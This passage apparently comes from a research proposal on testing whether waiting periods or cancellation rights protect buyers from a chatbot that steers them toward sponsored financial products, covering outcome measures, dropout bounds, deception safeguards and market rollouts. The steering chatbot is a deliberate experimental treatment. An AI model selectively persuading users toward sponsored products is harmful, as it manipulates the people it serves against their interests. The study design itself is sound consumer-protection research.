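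*Evaluating Deliberative Competence* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi, 2021) offers a way round this problem for products whose consequences can be stated plainly. It compares what people would pay for an investment described in the usual way, by its interest rate and term, with what they would pay for the same payout described as a sum of money on a certain date. The gap between the two prices measures how badly they have misunderstood the investment. If a participant would pay £8 for a savings plan just after the chat but £6.50 for a plain promise of the same payout, she is overvaluing the plan by £1.50. If the gap falls to 50p after a week, the wait has helped her.

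Their own results show that simpler measures can mislead. They tested a lesson on compound interest, with and without practice questions and feedback. Only the version with practice improved the quality of decisions, though both versions raised test scores and made people value interest-bearing investments more. The higher valuations looked like progress because most people undervalue these investments. But a lesson that kept the rhetoric and dropped most of the substance changed valuations about as much as the full lesson without practice. Similarly, a fall in risky investments after a delay would not prove that people were deciding better.

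Accuracy is an even simpler measure when there is a right answer, as with the savings plans, but most purchases depend on taste. A delay that helps people compare fees may not help them decide whether they want to lock their money away for five years.

### Dropouts, small stakes and deception

Planning for a fifth of participants to drop out is cautious but realistic. In *Investigating and Improving the Accuracy of US Citizens’ Beliefs*, a survey about COVID-19, 1,089 of 1,212 people recruited online (90%) came back after a week. *Systems Perspective of Amazon Mechanical Turk for Organizational Research* gives a return rate of 80% for surveys some weeks apart on another recruitment site. Who drops out matters more than how many, because if the people who don't return are those who have lost interest in the sponsored product, the delay will look less effective than it was.

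Hackenburg and colleagues used a method called Lee bounds to check whether uneven dropout between groups could explain their results in two of their studies. The method removes people from the group with the higher completion rate until the rates match, first in the way that most favours one conclusion and then in the way that most favours the other. For example, 90 of every 100 people might finish when they choose immediately, and 80 of every 100 when they wait. Removing ten of the 90 could put the sponsored share among those who chose immediately between 56% and 69%. If the share after the wait is 51%, the fall is between 5 and 18 percentage points, so dropout alone can't account for it.

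Low stakes are harder to correct. Giving each of 6,900 people a £10 product would cost £69,000. For the same money, the researchers could give one person in ten a £100 product. Larger sums might not make people reason better. Ambuehl and colleagues cite experiments in which stakes of a month's wages or more did little to reduce thinking errors, and a survey in which 58% of staff at an American university had spent less than an hour deciding on their retirement savings. But neither result shows whether people would use a week's delay differently if £20,000 depended on it.

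The trial also has to mislead people, because participants who know about the steering are no longer in the saver's position. Salvi and colleagues recruited people who had agreed to take part in studies involving deception. Jones and colleagues used a consent form that warned of some deception and promised a full explanation at the end. A deception that lasts a week needs further safeguards. The chatbot should be selective but never state anything false, and participants should not spend their own money. The researchers should send the explanation even to people who drop out, and let everyone exchange their product afterwards. They should also be careful about releasing transcripts. Hackenburg and colleagues withheld most of theirs, partly because conversations labelled with their effects could be used to train better persuaders.

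### Testing a delay in real markets

A regulator could introduce a waiting period in stages. For example, it could require investment companies to apply the wait to a random fifth of new customers in January, and to another fifth every two months. Until the last stage, customers with and without the wait would face the same prices and news. Customers would not know which group they were in until they tried to buy, so they could not rush to sign before the wait applied to them, as Chinese couples rushed to divorce before a waiting period took effect.

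The regulator would count how many people bought, how many went to another company, and how many later paid to leave the fund early. Comparing people who used a chatbot with people who bought through an ordinary web page would give only a rough estimate of the interaction, because customers choose which to use.

A price threshold allows another comparison. If a law delayed purchases above £5,000, buyers who spent £5,100 should resemble buyers who spent £4,900 in most other ways, so a sudden difference in how often they kept or regretted the purchase would probably be due to the delay. Sellers could spoil the comparison by charging £4,999 to avoid the delay. A cluster of sales just below the limit would be evidence of this, but it would also mean that the buyers on either side were no longer alike.

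India's central bank has proposed a threshold of this kind. According to Moneylife's *RBI’s Proposed Digital Payment Safeguards*, transfers of more than ₹10,000 to a new recipient could be delayed for up to an hour, during which the sender could cancel. But Electronic Payments International reported that payments to merchants would be exempt and that customers could probably opt out. So researchers could learn more about fraud than about shopping from this proposal.

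Payment records would show how many delayed purchases people cancel and whether they soon spend the money on something similar. Researchers could link payments to conversations by asking volunteers for their chat logs and bank records, although people willing to share these are unlikely to be typical. For purchases made inside a chatbot's own app, the developer already knows which conversations ended in a payment, and a regulator could require it to delay a random share of those payments.

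### Deciding in advance what the results would mean

With 690 people in each group, the margin of error for the interaction is about 7 points either way. The seven-day wait would pass its main test if the range around the estimate excluded zero, and fail if the range excluded the 10-point difference the trial was designed to find. An estimate of 9 points would therefore pass and an estimate of 2 points would fail. The researchers should report an estimate of 5 points as inconclusive.

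A fall in sponsored choices would not be enough to show that a delay works. People's choices should also match their informed choices more often, and the wait should help people the chatbot misled more than it hurts people it advised well. If sponsored choices fall but neither of these happens, the result counts against the delay.

The other groups would help legislators to choose between rules:

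| Result | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| Sales fall by the same proportion with both chatbots | No compulsory wait, since it mainly deters buyers |
| 24 hours works as well as 7 days | The shorter wait |
| The right to cancel works as well as waiting | The right to cancel, which delays nobody |
| Most silent buyers want the product when asked | Letting the choice stand, with a reminder that they can cancel |
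| Most silent buyers don't want the product when asked | A confirm-later rule |
| The benefit disappears when the chatbot sends messages | A wait only if the seller has to stay silent |
| The misled improve only if they checked a claim elsewhere | Independent information, with just enough time to read it |

The last result would need a further trial, because people who check claims may also be more careful in other ways. Researchers would have to give a randomly chosen half of the people waiting an independent comparison of the products on the first day.
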